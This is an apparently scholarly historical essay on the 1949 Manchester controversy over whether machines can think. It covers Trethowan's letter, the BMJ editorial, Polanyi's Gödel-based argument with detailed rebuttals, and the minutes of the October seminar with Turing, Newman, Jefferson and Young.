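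Trethowan was telling materialists, the people most likely to agree with Turing, that they had the most to fear. Someone who believes that thinking needs an immortal soul can dismiss Turing's forecast, since no engineer can build a soul. But a materialist believes that matter can think when it is arranged as a brain, so he has no general reason to deny that it could think when arranged as a machine, and he must take the danger seriously.

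Trethowan did not explain, at least in the sentences that Gonçalves quotes, why a thinking machine should be hostile. Turing had spoken of competition, which does not require hostility. Trethowan wrote only of "possible" hostility, and he may have thought the possibility too obvious to argue for. A machine with an intellect equal to ours could certainly get in our way if it had aims of its own, but having aims is a further step beyond competence in intellectual work. Machines might also come to rule people, as Butler's people feared, without any ill will.

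Trethowan's last worry was about the government. He said that people who believed human beings are "free" persons should ask themselves whether "the rulers of our country" agreed with Turing, or might one day agree. According to Gonçalves, he also drew attention to the institutions behind the British computing projects. This was a fair point, since the ACE belonged to a government laboratory. He seems to have feared that rulers who thought of people as machines would treat them as machines. Jefferson had similarly warned that the idea of thinking like machines suited certain political dogmas, but Trethowan asked about Britain's own rulers.

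The letter expresses two different fears, neither of which is evidence about whether a machine can think. One is about what people might do to each other once they believe in such machines, a fear already common among Turing's critics. The other is about what machines might do to people. Turing had not raised this in his interview, but the letter brought it into the dispute within three days, in a national newspaper.

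Gonçalves's thesis dates a letter by Newman to the same day and describes it as a sober attempt to clarify what electronic computing machines were. If the date is right, neither writer can have been answering the other, and Newman was responding to the interview and the press. Irvine told her friend that Newman was "trying to clear things up", referring to a letter printed in the week after the interview. Gonçalves's later article applies her phrase to Newman's note in the *British Medical Journal*, which she cannot have meant, because she wrote the day before that issue came out.

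### The British Medical Journal

The *British Medical Journal* of 25 June carried Jefferson's lecture, a note by Newman and an editorial about both. The editorial referred to Turing as "Mr. A. W. Turing", though his initials were A. M. It reported his remark that a machine might produce a sonnet which only another machine could appreciate, and commented, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously."

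This was a kind way for the journal to dismiss the claim about sonnets without accusing a colleague of Jefferson's of talking nonsense. The remark about the second machine was a joke, but the editorial writer did not separate it from the serious statement before it, that nobody can draw the line at sonnets. Denis Williams, a mathematician who had known Turing at King's College, Cambridge, wrote that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Gonçalves reads the sonnet remark as satire, in which Turing imitated his opponents' way of talking to expose its weakness. That may assume more planning than is likely in a telephone call, though the joke does turn Jefferson's standard against him.

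The editorial writer also argued that machines can be built to symbolise certain processes of thought, but that it is "merely bad logic" to conclude from this that machines will one day "fall in love, write sonnets, or rule their makers". He was right that this does not follow, since a machine that does long division gives us no reason to expect one that falls in love. But Turing reasoned from the universal machine and the premise that the brain, too, is a computing machine. Jefferson had at least attacked that premise, while the editorial's argument does not address it. Turing's claim was also weaker than a prediction, since by the editorial's own account he "did not exclude the possibility" of a machine's sonnet.

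Two of the writer's three examples are easy to trace. Jefferson had said that no mechanism could be "charmed by sex", and he and Turing had both spoken of sonnets. The third, machines that rule their makers, appears in neither Turing's interview nor Jefferson's famous passage. The writer may have remembered Trethowan's letter of eleven days before, or stories about robots, familiar since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word in the 1920s. By the end of June, two writers had raised the idea of dangerous machines in published replies to Turing, one as a warning and the other as an absurdity.

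Newman avoided all this in his note. He explained that the Manchester machine could handle many kinds of problem, and that a programmer could code it to play "a legally correct game of bridge, poker, or chess". This is a modest claim, because a program that picks permitted moves at random plays legally correct chess but will lose to almost anyone. Newman did not say that the machine could play well.

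The newspapers were asking, "Can all kinds of thought, logical, poetical, reflective, be imitated by machines?" Newman thought the first question should be whether "anything that can be called 'thought'" could be imitated, and if so, how much. He expected the most promising work to be within mathematics.

The change matters because the two questions require different evidence. Anyone who says that machines can imitate all kinds of thought must defend the claim for every kind, and a single failure refutes it. Jefferson meant the sonnet to be that failure. The answer to Newman's question is yes as soon as a machine does one thing that deserves the name of thought, so a person could fully concede Jefferson's point about the sonnet and still find out something interesting about machines. Newman's question is also a matter of degree, so experiments can make progress on it year by year, whereas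 nobody could test "all kinds of thought" with the computer then in Manchester.

Gonçalves thinks Turing's remark on sonnets shows that he drew no line between the two questions. Turing did speak about every field at once, but he was replying to a critic who had put the matter in those terms, and a reporter wanted his answer the same day. His sentence about needing experience with the machine is close to what Newman wrote two weeks later. Turing and Newman differed more about what to tell the public than about how to proceed.

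### The affair at the Newmans'

Irvine's letter describes how the press pursued the Newmans. The first call came at midnight on the Friday, presumably as soon as Saturday's *Times* was available, from a sub-editor on a local paper who wanted a story. More calls followed all weekend. By the Sunday Newman was getting gruff, and when he asked one reporter what the newspaper wanted, the reporter replied, "Only to photograph your brain." Irvine blamed Jefferson's lecture, which she thought had broken a peaceful silence and started first *The Times* and then the tabloids on a "stampede for stories & pictures".

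She did not blame Turing. She described him as "wildly innocent about the ways of reporters", with a bad stammer when he was nervous or puzzled, and said the piece came as a great shock to him. She called the remarks "fantastic" and wrote that *The Times* had "attributed" them to him, which suggests she was not sure he had said them in quite that form.

Gonçalves thinks the reporter is unlikely to have changed Turing's words much, because they are witty and articulate like his other writing. The sonnet joke, at least, is surely his. Jefferson remembered Turing making it to him in person, although Jefferson was writing in 1960 and the newspaper could have influenced his memory. Irvine's evidence doesn't contradict this, since Turing might well have said every word and still been shocked to see it in *The Times*, under a headline about sonnets, as the view of his university. She was also Turing's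 friend and the wife of the man who had to deal with the consequences, which may have inclined her to the kindest explanation, that Turing had acted innocently.

More importantly, Irvine wrote in the same letter that it sometimes made her feel "very queer & uncomfortable" to hear her husband and Turing quietly chatting about the machine in the garden. Newman hoped to teach it to see a joke. It would probably learn chess in the autumn, and he was to play the first game against it, with a wager that he would win. She did not mind any of that, but she was disturbed by Turing's remark that at a later stage "we shan't understand how it does it, we'll have lost track".

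Hodges's judgement needs qualifying for Newman, because the interview was at variance with anything he would have said to a newspaper, but not with what he said at home. His hope of teaching a computer to see a joke, even if partly a joke itself, shows that he was interested in how far a computer could think. Gonçalves concludes that Newman kept his views to his close circle while Turing spoke his mind. As far as anyone knows, Williams had no such private hopes, so Hodges's judgement can stand for him.

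Turing's remark comes closer than anything in the interview to what he would say in 1951. He expected machines to reach a point at which their makers could no longer follow what they were doing, and he had said so privately by 24 June 1949. Irvine gave no date for the conversation and wrote of something that happened "sometimes", so it may well have taken place before Jefferson's lecture. If it did, neither Jefferson nor Trethowan can have given him the idea. This is not yet the idea that machines will take control, since someone who cannot explain how a machine chose its move at chess may still be able to switch it off. But people who can no longer follow a machine's reasoning have lost one way of knowing what it will do next, and Irvine, who was neither a mathematician nor an opponent of Turing's, saw at once that this was disturbing.

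### What the reporter left out

*The Times* piece quotes a few sentences from a conversation of unknown length. The reporter did not print his questions, so we can't tell whether Turing brought up the sonnet himself or was pressed on it, or whether he qualified the claim about equal terms in a sentence the paper left out. The quoted remarks are more reliable than the final paragraph, which summarises the University's research. A shorthand note might preserve a joke almost word for word, but "would be directed to" in the summary could be the reporter's version of something much more tentative, such as a hope. Trethowan denounced the research programme described in this summary.

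No reply from Turing to Trethowan is known. He may not have seen the letter, but reporters were ringing the Newmans all weekend, so someone probably mentioned it to him. In his 1950 paper he replied to a theological objection and to the fear that the consequences of thinking machines would be "too dreadful", but he did not name Trethowan in either reply. He had written down earlier versions of both objections in 1948, before Trethowan's letter.

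## Polanyi's circulated paper on whether a machine can represent the mind

Polanyi wrote "Can the mind be represented by a machine?" before the October seminar. The paper is dated 13 September 1949, and its subtitle describes it as notes for discussion on 27 October. According to Gonçalves, Polanyi sent it to Newman and Turing several weeks before the seminar. Blum was the first to publish it, from a copy in Polanyi's papers in Chicago. In the paper, Polanyi asked whether a machine could reason in all the ways a mind can. He did not write about feelings, which Jefferson had argued from, or hostile machines, which Trethowan had warned about.

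Polanyi began by equating computing machines with formal systems. A machine, he wrote, can do exactly what a logical procedure can do if it handles symbols by exact rules and announces results such as "A is a proof of B" by the same rules. Real machines break down and real rules leave doubtful cases, so he asked his readers to imagine a machine that never fails and rules that are never ambiguous. Equating the two was a fair starting point, which Turing's own work of 1936 supports, and it allowed Polanyi to treat theorems about formal systems as theorems about machines.

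Polanyi's argument has five steps. He took the first two from mathematical logic and the next two from judgement in law and in science. In the fifth, he denied that the mind is the product of a mechanical brain.

### Gödel's theorem

In a formal system, a proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a clerk or a machine can do it. The German mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to reduce all of mathematics to such a system. In 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that this is impossible even for arithmetic.

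Take any consistent system F that is strong enough for elementary arithmetic. Gödel gave every formula and every proof in F a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers that F can express. He then built a sentence G which states, in effect, that F contains no proof of G. Suppose F did prove G. F could then also confirm that this proof exists, which is exactly what G denies, and so F would prove both G and its opposite. A consistent system never does this, so F does not prove G. But that is what G states, and therefore G is true. (If F meets a slightly stronger condition than consistency, it cannot disprove G either.)

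Adding G to the axioms of F gives a larger system, F1, which proves G because G is one of its axioms. But F1 is also a formal system, so Gödel's method yields a new sentence, G1, that F1 cannot prove. Adding G1 gives F2, which has a Gödel sentence G2, and so on for ever.

Polanyi thought this series provided an "inexhaustible procedure" for discovering new mathematical truths, and that no one could ever formalise this procedure. He inferred that only a human mind could carry it out, and wrote, "I regard this argument as conclusive."

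It is not conclusive, because every step in the series follows the same recipe. A short program could do the work:

1. Write down the axioms of the current system.
2. Use Gödel's method to write out that system's Gödel sentence.
3. Add the sentence to the axioms and go back to the beginning.

With enough time and storage, the program will assert G, G1, G2 and any later member of the series. Only the programmer needs to understand Gödel's proof, because the machine just follows instructions.

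This machine doesn't escape Gödel's theorem either. The axioms of F and all the sentences the machine will ever add form a system whose axioms a machine can list, so it is also a formal system. If it is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine will never assert. A person who understands the program can write that sentence down and accept it, but so can a second machine with a slightly longer program, which will have a Gödel sentence of its own. Polanyi was right that no single machine completes the process, but he had not shown that any person does.

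Turing knew this subject better than anyone else in Manchester. In his 1939 paper "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals", he studied what happens when a logician extends a system beyond the whole infinite series, and then beyond further infinite series. Each stage needs a name from which one can work out its axioms, and no mechanical test can tell good names from bad ones in every case. At some point, therefore, a mathematician must judge that a name is good. Turing called this judgement "intuition", and Blum believes Polanyi had this part of the paper in mind when he appealed to Gödel.

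If so, Polanyi left out the best part, which is that Turing had found a case no rule covers. A rule always covers the series in Polanyi's own paper. Even Turing's result wouldn't have proved Polanyi's conclusion, because he would also have needed to show that people judge the names correctly where every machine must fail.

### How we know that G is true

Polanyi wrote that when we reflect on the proof that a formula is undecidable, "we are compelled to conclude that it is true". But the reasoning about G shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a machine working within F can prove that too. A person gets further than the machine only by adding that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so support for that claim has to come from outside F.

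People sometimes have good grounds for believing that a system is consistent, and hardly any mathematician doubts that ordinary arithmetic is. But confidence in larger systems has turned out to be wrong. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system from which he meant to derive arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction. An inconsistent system of the usual kind proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who felt compelled to accept the Gödel sentence of Frege's system would have been mistaken.

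The difficulty is greatest in the case where Polanyi most needed certainty, that of a machine M that would produce exactly the mathematical statements some mathematician would ever accept as proved. To outdo M, the mathematician would have to recognise M as a description of himself and also know that M is consistent. Nobody has such a description, and it would be so long and complicated that he could hardly be sure it was consistent. So the mathematician may well be equivalent to M and, like M, unable to prove M's Gödel sentence.

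Gödel held a view similar to Polanyi's. The logician Wilfried Sieg notes that Gödel claimed in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians, and that the idea of the mind infinitely surpassing any finite machine was central to a lecture Gödel gave in 1951. But Gödel was more careful than Polanyi about what he had proved. He argued in the lecture that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human being can ever solve. He believed the first, but he knew that his theorem did not rule out the second.

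### Tarski on truth, and the notes in the margin

Polanyi then generalised from Gödel's proof to what he called reflection, the mind's ability to examine its own operations and draw new conclusions from them. He mentioned the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had compared all mathematical innovation to mathematical induction. Induction proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Induction is a poor example for Polanyi's purpose, because formal systems of arithmetic normally have it among their axioms, and a machine can apply it like any other.

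The work of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave Polanyi better material. The sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false. Tarski showed that no consistent formal language of the usual kind can contain a word for "true" that applies to all its own sentences, because the language would then allow this paradox. Discussing truth in one language therefore requires a second, richer language, called a metalanguage, and discussing truth in the metalanguage requires a third. "Our minds however are not similarly limited," Polanyi wrote. He thought people could always reflect on the truth of anything they had said.

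Above this sentence, someone has written on the Chicago copy, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes."

The objection is a good one. English speakers who apply the word "true" to any sentence, including sentences about truth, face the same paradox. If they avoid it by discussing one level of language at a time, they are doing what Tarski's logician does. A machine could also move from one level to the next. Tarski defines truth for simple sentences first and then for compound ones, so that "A and B", for example, is true when A is true and B is true. A program could write out such a definition for one level in the language of the next.

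The same reader made two comments on the Gödel step. Polanyi had written that Gödel's results concern "arithmetic and advanced geometry", which the reader correctly amended to "rather: number theory". Polanyi also claimed that no one could formalise the procedure. The reader replied that this was true only within the same language, and added, "But we can formalize the meta-language." Blum thinks that the reader was "kicking at an open door", because Polanyi had already brought metalanguages into his argument. Blum's reading is too kind to Polanyi, who used metalanguages to argue that the mind always escapes formal rules, whereas the reader's point was that the escape can itself follow rules.

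Blum compared the handwriting with manuscripts in the Turing Archive and says the comments could be Turing's, which Gonçalves also thinks possible. There is little other evidence. Newman received the paper too and raised much the same objection at the seminar, so the content of the comments fits him as well as it fits Turing. The copy is among Polanyi's papers, which suggests that Polanyi saw the comments at some point. If he saw them before 27 October, he went into the seminar knowing the main objection to his argument and left the argument unchanged.

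### Newman's reply and Turing's

The seminar's brief minutes begin with Newman's answer to Polanyi. He said that the new Gödel sentences are produced by "a definite rule", so a machine can produce them. He added that logic could not settle the question of minds and machines, which "must rest on a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new", and that people should work on that experimentally.

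Blum takes Newman to be conceding that machines cannot do anything new. Gonçalves takes him to mean that only experiments can decide this, which is more likely, because nobody proposes experiments on a point he has already conceded. Newman probably meant that Polanyi's side needed this belief once the argument from logic had failed. He also suggested a much harder test, saying that the interesting question was whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper, which seemed to require "an original set of syntheses". Any machine can apply Gödel's method once programmed to, but Gödel had to invent it. By asking this question, Newman kept the most plausible part of Polanyi's view, that discovery is harder to mechanise than proof, without claiming that a theorem makes it impossible.

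Turing had answered the argument from Gödel two and a half years before Polanyi wrote his paper. In his London lecture of February 1947, he imagined a machine meant to sort the provable formulas of a system from the unprovable ones without ever giving a wrong answer. Logicians had shown that such a machine must sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician faced with the same formula would look for new methods of proof and might succeed. Turing called the comparison unfair, because a mathematician who tries new methods makes blunders, and his colleagues forgive him and let him try again. If the machine were also allowed to make mistakes, the theorems would no longer rule out its success. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

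The weak point in Polanyi's argument is that Gödel's theorem sets a limit for consistent systems, and a person who makes mistakes and later corrects them is not obviously consistent. A machine that worked the same way could assert a false statement, later detect the contradiction and withdraw the statement. Polanyi compared an ideal machine that never errs with a human mind, but counted only the mind's successes.

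Turing returned to the subject in *Mind* in 1950, under the heading "The Mathematical Objection". He preferred his own 1936 theorem to Gödel's because his was directly about machines. In the imitation game, the questioner could describe a machine in full and ask, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" The machine being questioned would answer wrongly or never answer if the described machine was related to it in a certain simple way. Turing's short reply was that nobody had proved that humans are free of such limits.

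Turing admitted that this was too quick. When a machine gives a wrong answer to the critical question, we know that it is wrong and feel superior. Turing thought the feeling genuine but not very important. People give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pride in a machine's failure. They also defeat only one machine at a time, and there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". A man may be cleverer than a given machine, but other machines may be cleverer still. In his interview with *The Times*, Turing had gone no further than machines competing with people on equal terms. Here, in answering the mathematical objection, he raised the possibility of machines that surpass a clever man, though he did not suggest that they would take control.

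Turing's point about beating one machine at a time is the weaker of the two. The philosopher J. R. Lucas challenged it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, which he read in Oxford on 30 October 1959, ten years after the Manchester seminar. Lucas argued that anyone who holds that the mind is a machine must hold that it is some particular machine. An opponent therefore needs only to show, for each machine offered as a model of his mind, that he can do something it cannot. He does not have to defeat all machines at once. Lucas was right about what a refutation would require, but he still had to assume that a person can see the truth of the Gödel sentence for whichever machine is offered, which requires knowing that the machine is consistent. Turing's remark about human error therefore does more to defeat the objection than his remark about all machines. He relied on the point about error again in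 *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), where he called the risk of mistakes an unavoidable consequence of a mathematician's ability to find new methods.

### Judges and scientists

In Polanyi's argument, the steps on judgement and induction do not depend on Gödel's work. Polanyi himself said that people might find it easier to establish the distinction between rules and their interpretation by informal argument.

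Polanyi took his example from the law. Reformers in France and Switzerland had repeatedly tried to make judges apply written codes strictly, to stop them from making law while claiming to interpret it. The attempts failed, and systems of interpretation grew up around the codes. Polanyi thought this was inevitable, because no set of rules can contain everything a judge needs to apply it sensibly to a particular case.

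Polanyi supported this with a passage from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. To decide whether a case falls under a rule, one might look for a second rule about how to apply the first. But someone must then decide how to apply the second rule, and adding a third leaves the same problem. Kant concluded that judgement is a special talent "which cannot be taught, but must be practised". Polanyi added that a talent nobody can teach cannot be built into a machine either.

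Kant's reasoning shows that people must sooner or later apply a rule without consulting another one, but the same is true of a computer. When the Manchester machine reached an instruction to subtract, its circuits carried out the subtraction without looking up a further instruction on how to read that one. Since the chain of rules can end in wiring as well as in a trained judge, it doesn't show that a judge has something no mechanism could have.

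Polanyi's added step is weaker, and the passage he quoted counts against it, because Kant said that people acquire judgement by practice. Turing had spoken in 1947 of machines that would learn from experience, and a machine that learnt to decide cases this way might acquire a skill its builders could not have written down as rules. Polanyi could reply that the machine would still be following a program at every moment. That is true, but the program would specify how the machine should change with experience, not how to decide a case about a disputed will.

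In 1950 Turing distinguished "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can know and follow, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. Turing agreed that no one could write rules of conduct for every situation, and gave the example of a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. But it does not follow that no laws of behaviour govern the driver's body. The failure of the French and Swiss codes is good evidence that the rules of conduct for judges are incomplete, but it has no bearing on whether laws of nature govern a judge's brain.

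Polanyi argued that scientists also depend on judgement. They accept some conclusions from experience and reject others, and "there exists no formal criteria" for telling the two apart. So in his view, whenever we rely on induction, or reasoning from past cases to new ones, we trust a faculty that no machine can have.

Polanyi gave no example in the paper, but his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) has several. If someone tries to train a horse to live without food, the experiment fails after its longest run of successes, when the horse starves. Nor does a person's life expectancy increase with each day they survive. Expecting whatever has happened so far to continue is therefore a bad rule, and a scientist has to know which regularities to trust.

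Polanyi's premise was reasonable, since philosophers had not found a complete set of rules for induction, but his conclusion does not follow. A machine might weigh evidence by a method that works fairly well and sometimes fails, and scientists do no better. Polanyi was also mistaken about what relying on induction commits us to. A person who trusts his own conclusions from experience must believe that his way of reaching them is reliable, but he need not hold any view on whether the process in his brain is mechanical.

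Unlike the argument from Gödel, these two steps usefully point to work that a programmer would find very hard to reduce to instructions, such as reading a statute or choosing between theories. Anyone who proposed to build a thinking machine by writing down the rules of each skill would have had reason to worry. Turing shared at least some of this worry, which is partly why he wanted machines that learn.

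Polanyi concluded that if the brain works like a machine, it cannot determine the mind, and that if it does determine the mind, it must obey laws "hitherto inconceivable" that let it do what no formal procedure can. Jefferson simply set the mind apart from mechanism, but Polanyi allowed that a future science might explain the mind. Blum compares Polanyi's position to one described by the physicist Roger Penrose, that consciousness is a scientific problem for which the right science may not yet exist.

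Polanyi was consistent in accepting this result, but it required either a mind that the brain does not control or a physics that nobody had yet imagined, and he had no independent evidence for either. Readers who doubt the earlier steps have good reason to keep the ordinary view that the brain obeys known laws.

### *Personal Knowledge*

Polanyi kept working on the argument for nine years. In *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, Mullins (2023) traces it from the seminar paper through a three-page 1951 article, "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics", and a 1954 lecture in Chicago to the book. In the article, Polanyi put more weight on what he called "semantic operations", the acts by which a person gives meaning to the symbols of a formal system. He had mentioned a "semantic function" at the seminar in reply to Newman, and this idea gradually replaced Gödel's theorem in his argument.

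In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi withdrew his original claim about Gödel's theorem. He wrote that Turing had shown that one could devise a machine to "construct and assert as new axioms an indefinite sequence of Gödelian sentences". In 1949 Polanyi had said that no computing machine could do this. He now classed it as routine, along with an ordinary game of chess, and said that a machine can perform any art as far as people can specify its rules.

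In a footnote Polanyi traced Turing's result to a communication at the Manchester seminar and said that the 1939 paper had foreshadowed it. The minutes record no such contribution from Turing. At that point they show him only stressing the importance of the universal machine, while Newman says that a machine can produce the Gödel sentences. Polanyi may have confused the two men after nine years, or the minutes may have left something out. Turing may also have contributed in writing, since Blum found in Polanyi's papers a one-page typed statement about machines that test the descriptions of other machines, with Turing's name on it in Polanyi's hand. The statement might belong to the seminar, but the opening words that Blum prints do not mention Gödel.

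Polanyi also accepted in the book that our trust in a system's consistency is always uncertain, because proving it depends on a wider system that we must trust in turn. He no longer saw this as an objection, since he now held that all knowledge involves a personal commitment that goes beyond proof. He described accepting a Gödel sentence as a very small example of the leap a discoverer makes. This position is more modest and better, but if nobody can be certain that the system is consistent, Gödel's theorem can't show that people know something machines cannot.

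Polanyi nevertheless kept his conclusion that machines do not think, and based it on what a machine is. Blum (2009), in *The Immortality of the Intellect Revived*, begins with the central sentence, in which Polanyi calls a machine "the instrument of a person who relies on it". On this view, a calculator adds only because somebody reads its marks as numbers and trusts it to work properly. Without such a person, electrical changes would still occur in the machine, but they would not be arithmetic.

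This describes a desk calculator well. It is much less clear whether it would hold for a machine that learnt from experience and pursued its own aims, which was the kind of machine in dispute. The brain raises a similar difficulty, because a neurologist can describe it as a mechanism. Polanyi replied that in this case the purposes belong to the patient, not the neurologist. He was surely right, but he then needed a way to tell which mechanisms have purposes of their own, and calling one of them a machine could not settle that.

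Polanyi dismissed the imitation game in another footnote. He wrote that Turing had replaced the question of whether machines can think with an experimental one, whether someone could build a machine "to deceive us as to its own nature" as well as a human being could. Deception is part of the game, since the machine has to pass for a person, but it is not essential to Turing's idea. In the oral examination on the sonnet, the machine does not have to hide what it is, and the examiner learns whether it can explain and defend its choice of words.

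Polanyi would not have accepted the oral examination either. He granted that a machine might one day simulate thought and feeling well enough to deceive us completely, but he held that no later experience could justify treating as identical "two things known from the start to be different in their nature". Someone who already knows that minds and machines differ in nature needs no test, but Turing proposed one because he did not think anybody knew this.

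## The minutes of the seminar of 27 October 1949

Polanyi's paper set the subject for a seminar in the Manchester philosophy department on the afternoon and evening of Thursday 27 October 1949. An unnamed member of the department took notes, which survive as a five-page typescript. They are the only known record from 1949 of a face-to-face discussion among Turing, Jefferson and Polanyi.

### The typescript

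Wolfe Mays, then a young lecturer in the department, kept a copy of the minutes and later gave it to Hodges and Copeland. Hodges put images of the pages online as *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*, and Copeland published a transcript in 2005 as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Blum printed Polanyi's copy, from Chicago. It has a covering note saying the recipient may like to have the notes as a record, so the department probably sent copies to the speakers. Nobody knows whether any of them corrected the minutes.

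The minutes are described in their heading as a "rough draft". The first session takes up five short entries. The second began at 6.40 p.m. and fills nearly all the rest. Six remarks have a row of dots and a question mark where the speaker's name should be. One man, listed as "Hewell (?)" from the research staff of the chemical firm ICI, remains unidentified. Most entries are summaries in the note-taker's words, so even a striking phrase may not be the speaker's exact words. According to Gonçalves, Jonathan Swinton has guessed that the note-taker was Desmond Henry, who had just joined the department.

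The speakers came from several departments. Besides Turing and Newman, the mathematicians were Maurice Bartlett, professor of mathematical statistics, and Bernhard Neumann, a lecturer. Young and Jefferson spoke about the brain, and Emmet and Polanyi about philosophy. Freddie Williams, whose group had built the computer, did not attend. In *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, Swinton says he does not know whether Emmet left Williams out or Williams chose to stay away.

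Accounts differ on who organised and led the seminar. Swinton writes that Emmet "pulled together" the meeting to grapple with Turing's claims, and Blum also names her as the organiser. Gonçalves gives Polanyi a larger part. He writes in his thesis that Polanyi led the first session and Emmet chaired the second, and in a later article that they jointly invited the guests and shared the chair. The minutes don't name a chairman, but they fit this division of the sessions, because the first opens with Newman answering Polanyi and the second with Emmet setting out questions. Most likely Emmet called the meeting and Polanyi supplied its subject.

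Henry himself is a third candidate for organiser of the seminar. His daughter's *Account of the Henry display talk of 05/05/2017 as delivered and submitted* (O'Hanrahan, 2017) reports that an acquaintance from his last years remembered him saying that he had organised it and that Turing first presented his test there. The minutes mention no test. A friend offered a passage from Boden in support, but it names Emmet and Mays, not Henry. Henry was a lecturer in his first weeks, and he may well have helped with the arrangements, but he is unlikely to have brought these professors together.

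### Purpose by trial and error

After Newman answered the argument from Gödel, Jefferson said that he would accept breathing as mechanical but not "Mind". In the next entry, Turing said that one may "play about" with a machine and get the result one wants without knowing why. He added that building a machine and running it both involve something of this kind.

Blum reads too much into this remark in concluding that, if it was a reply to Jefferson, Turing was rejecting a mechanistic approach to physiology. An engineer who adjusts a circuit until it works, without knowing why it now works, has no reason to think that anything but electricity is involved. If Turing was answering Jefferson, he more likely meant that our ignorance of how the mind works is no evidence that it isn't a mechanism. He used the same idea against Polanyi later that evening.

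Emmet opened the second session with three topics: the analogy between machine and brain, the physiology, and whether there are limits to what a machine can do. Someone then asked whether one can "put a purpose into a machine". Turing thought that trial and error could do it, and defined purpose as "use of previous combinations plus trial and error".

The definition is terse, but it implies a machine that tries various actions, records the combinations that brought it nearer some goal, and uses those first the next time. Later in the evening Turing added that random operation can become regular once a tendency has begun to prevail. A machine that started by acting at random would then come to behave as though it were pursuing a goal.

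Mays commented half a century later that Turing was obviously thinking of feedback devices that home in on a target, and that such a device has a purpose only because a human being programmed it in. Gonçalves objects that this confuses Turing's views with Wiener's, and he connects Turing's remark with his plans for machines that learn. He is probably right about that, since a simple feedback device has no need of "previous combinations". But Mays's point about purpose still holds, because Turing had explained how a machine might get better at pursuing a goal but not where the goal would come from. Trial and error needs a criterion of success before it can begin, and in 1949 only the builder could have chosen one.

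### Brain traces, memory and models

The physiologists took up much of the evening, and they disagreed with each other as much as with the mathematicians. Young complained that his subject was not progressing because no one knew what to measure. Physiologists, unlike the engineers, had not made the system they studied, and he wondered whether both groups could use the same approach. Newman suggested studying the computer from the outside, as if its design were unknown, and then trying the same methods on the brain. An unnamed speaker added that one could send impulses into the machine and see what happened, as physiologists did with nerves.

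Jefferson and Young then argued about the electroencephalogram (E.E.G.), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Jefferson thought it too coarse to be much use. He said that recording from an exposed brain gives no better a trace than recording through the skull, and that the trace varies with blood sugar and other things, so one can never be sure of having a normal subject. He did mention that the trace stops if a man has to multiply 13 by 17, which seems relevant to thought. Young replied that the method suits the study of cells in large groups, and that comparing people, or animals, would deal with the variation.

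Young reported an experiment on memory in octopuses. An octopus that has learnt a very simple trick normally remembers it for eight to ten days, but forgets it within five or six minutes if the experimenter cuts out a certain centre of cells. Newman asked whether this supported the idea of a store of electrical charges, like the one in the Manchester machine. The question was natural because the octopus seemed to keep its memories in a definite place, as the machine kept each digit at a definite place on the face of a tube.

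Jefferson disagreed, saying that nobody knew where the stores were and that memory remains when a surgeon removes part of a brain. Young, despite his work on the octopus, now said that storage seemed to be in the whole brain and not in any one part. Newman objected that there must be a limit to how much one could remove. Jefferson agreed, but asked what the last remaining cells had been doing in the meantime. This was a problem for any simple comparison with the computer of 1949, in which losing a tube meant losing the digits on it. It is a less serious problem for Turing's general argument, since engineers can also keep copies of a record in several places.

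During a discussion of where the brain stores memories, Newman proposed that the group start as the atomists had, with a "billiard ball" hypothesis, one that is obviously wrong but gives people something to work from. The early atomists were right that atoms exist, though wrong to picture them as little hard balls. Young and Jefferson both agreed with Newman's proposal. Blum takes the hypothesis to be that the mind is a machine, which would make Newman call that idea obviously wrong, but Newman was recommending a way to proceed with the problem of memory storage.

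Polanyi asked how anyone could make a model of seeing stereoscopically, and whether one could get from the model to the idea of "seeing in depth". An engineer could build a device that works out distances by comparing the pictures from two cameras, but Polanyi evidently thought that something would still be missing, as Jefferson had thought of a machine that wrote a sonnet without feeling. Newman answered that a model assumes some quantitative solution and leaves the rest out, but he did not say whether the rest included anything that matters for thinking. Jefferson added that many models are not worth making, because one knows beforehand what they will do. Young accepted this as logic but said that one learns a great deal from such models "intuitively", and Newman agreed.

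### "Yes – mathematicians"

Hewell brought the discussion back to machines by describing choice as rejecting one possible action in favour of another incompatible with it. Turing then described a machine that can deal with incompatible statements. When it reaches a contradiction, it has a mechanism for going back over what led to it.

It is unclear from the copies of the minutes how Turing began the remark. In Copeland's transcript the machine "may be bad with incompatibles", which makes the remark a concession. Polanyi's copy has "bed", with a clear *e*, and Blum passes on a suggestion that the typist meant "fed". In that case Turing conceded nothing and only said that someone might give the machine incompatible statements, before going on to what it would do next. "Bed" is one letter away from either word. "Fed" seems slightly the better guess, because one would expect a contradiction to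 come out if incompatible statements go in. The rest of the remark means the same on both readings.

Jefferson thought this counted against the machine, and asked whether human beings do this kind of thing. Turing replied, "Yes – mathematicians," and the note-taker recorded a murmur of "are mathematicians human beings?"

Turing's answer was serious as well as funny. A mathematician who has derived 0 = 1 from four assumptions knows that he has made a slip or that at least one assumption is false. He goes back through the steps, finds which assumptions each used, and works out what to give up. A machine that kept a list of the assumptions behind every line could do much the same. Turing had said in 1947 that a machine could be intelligent only if it could make mistakes, and at the seminar he described how it might recover from them.

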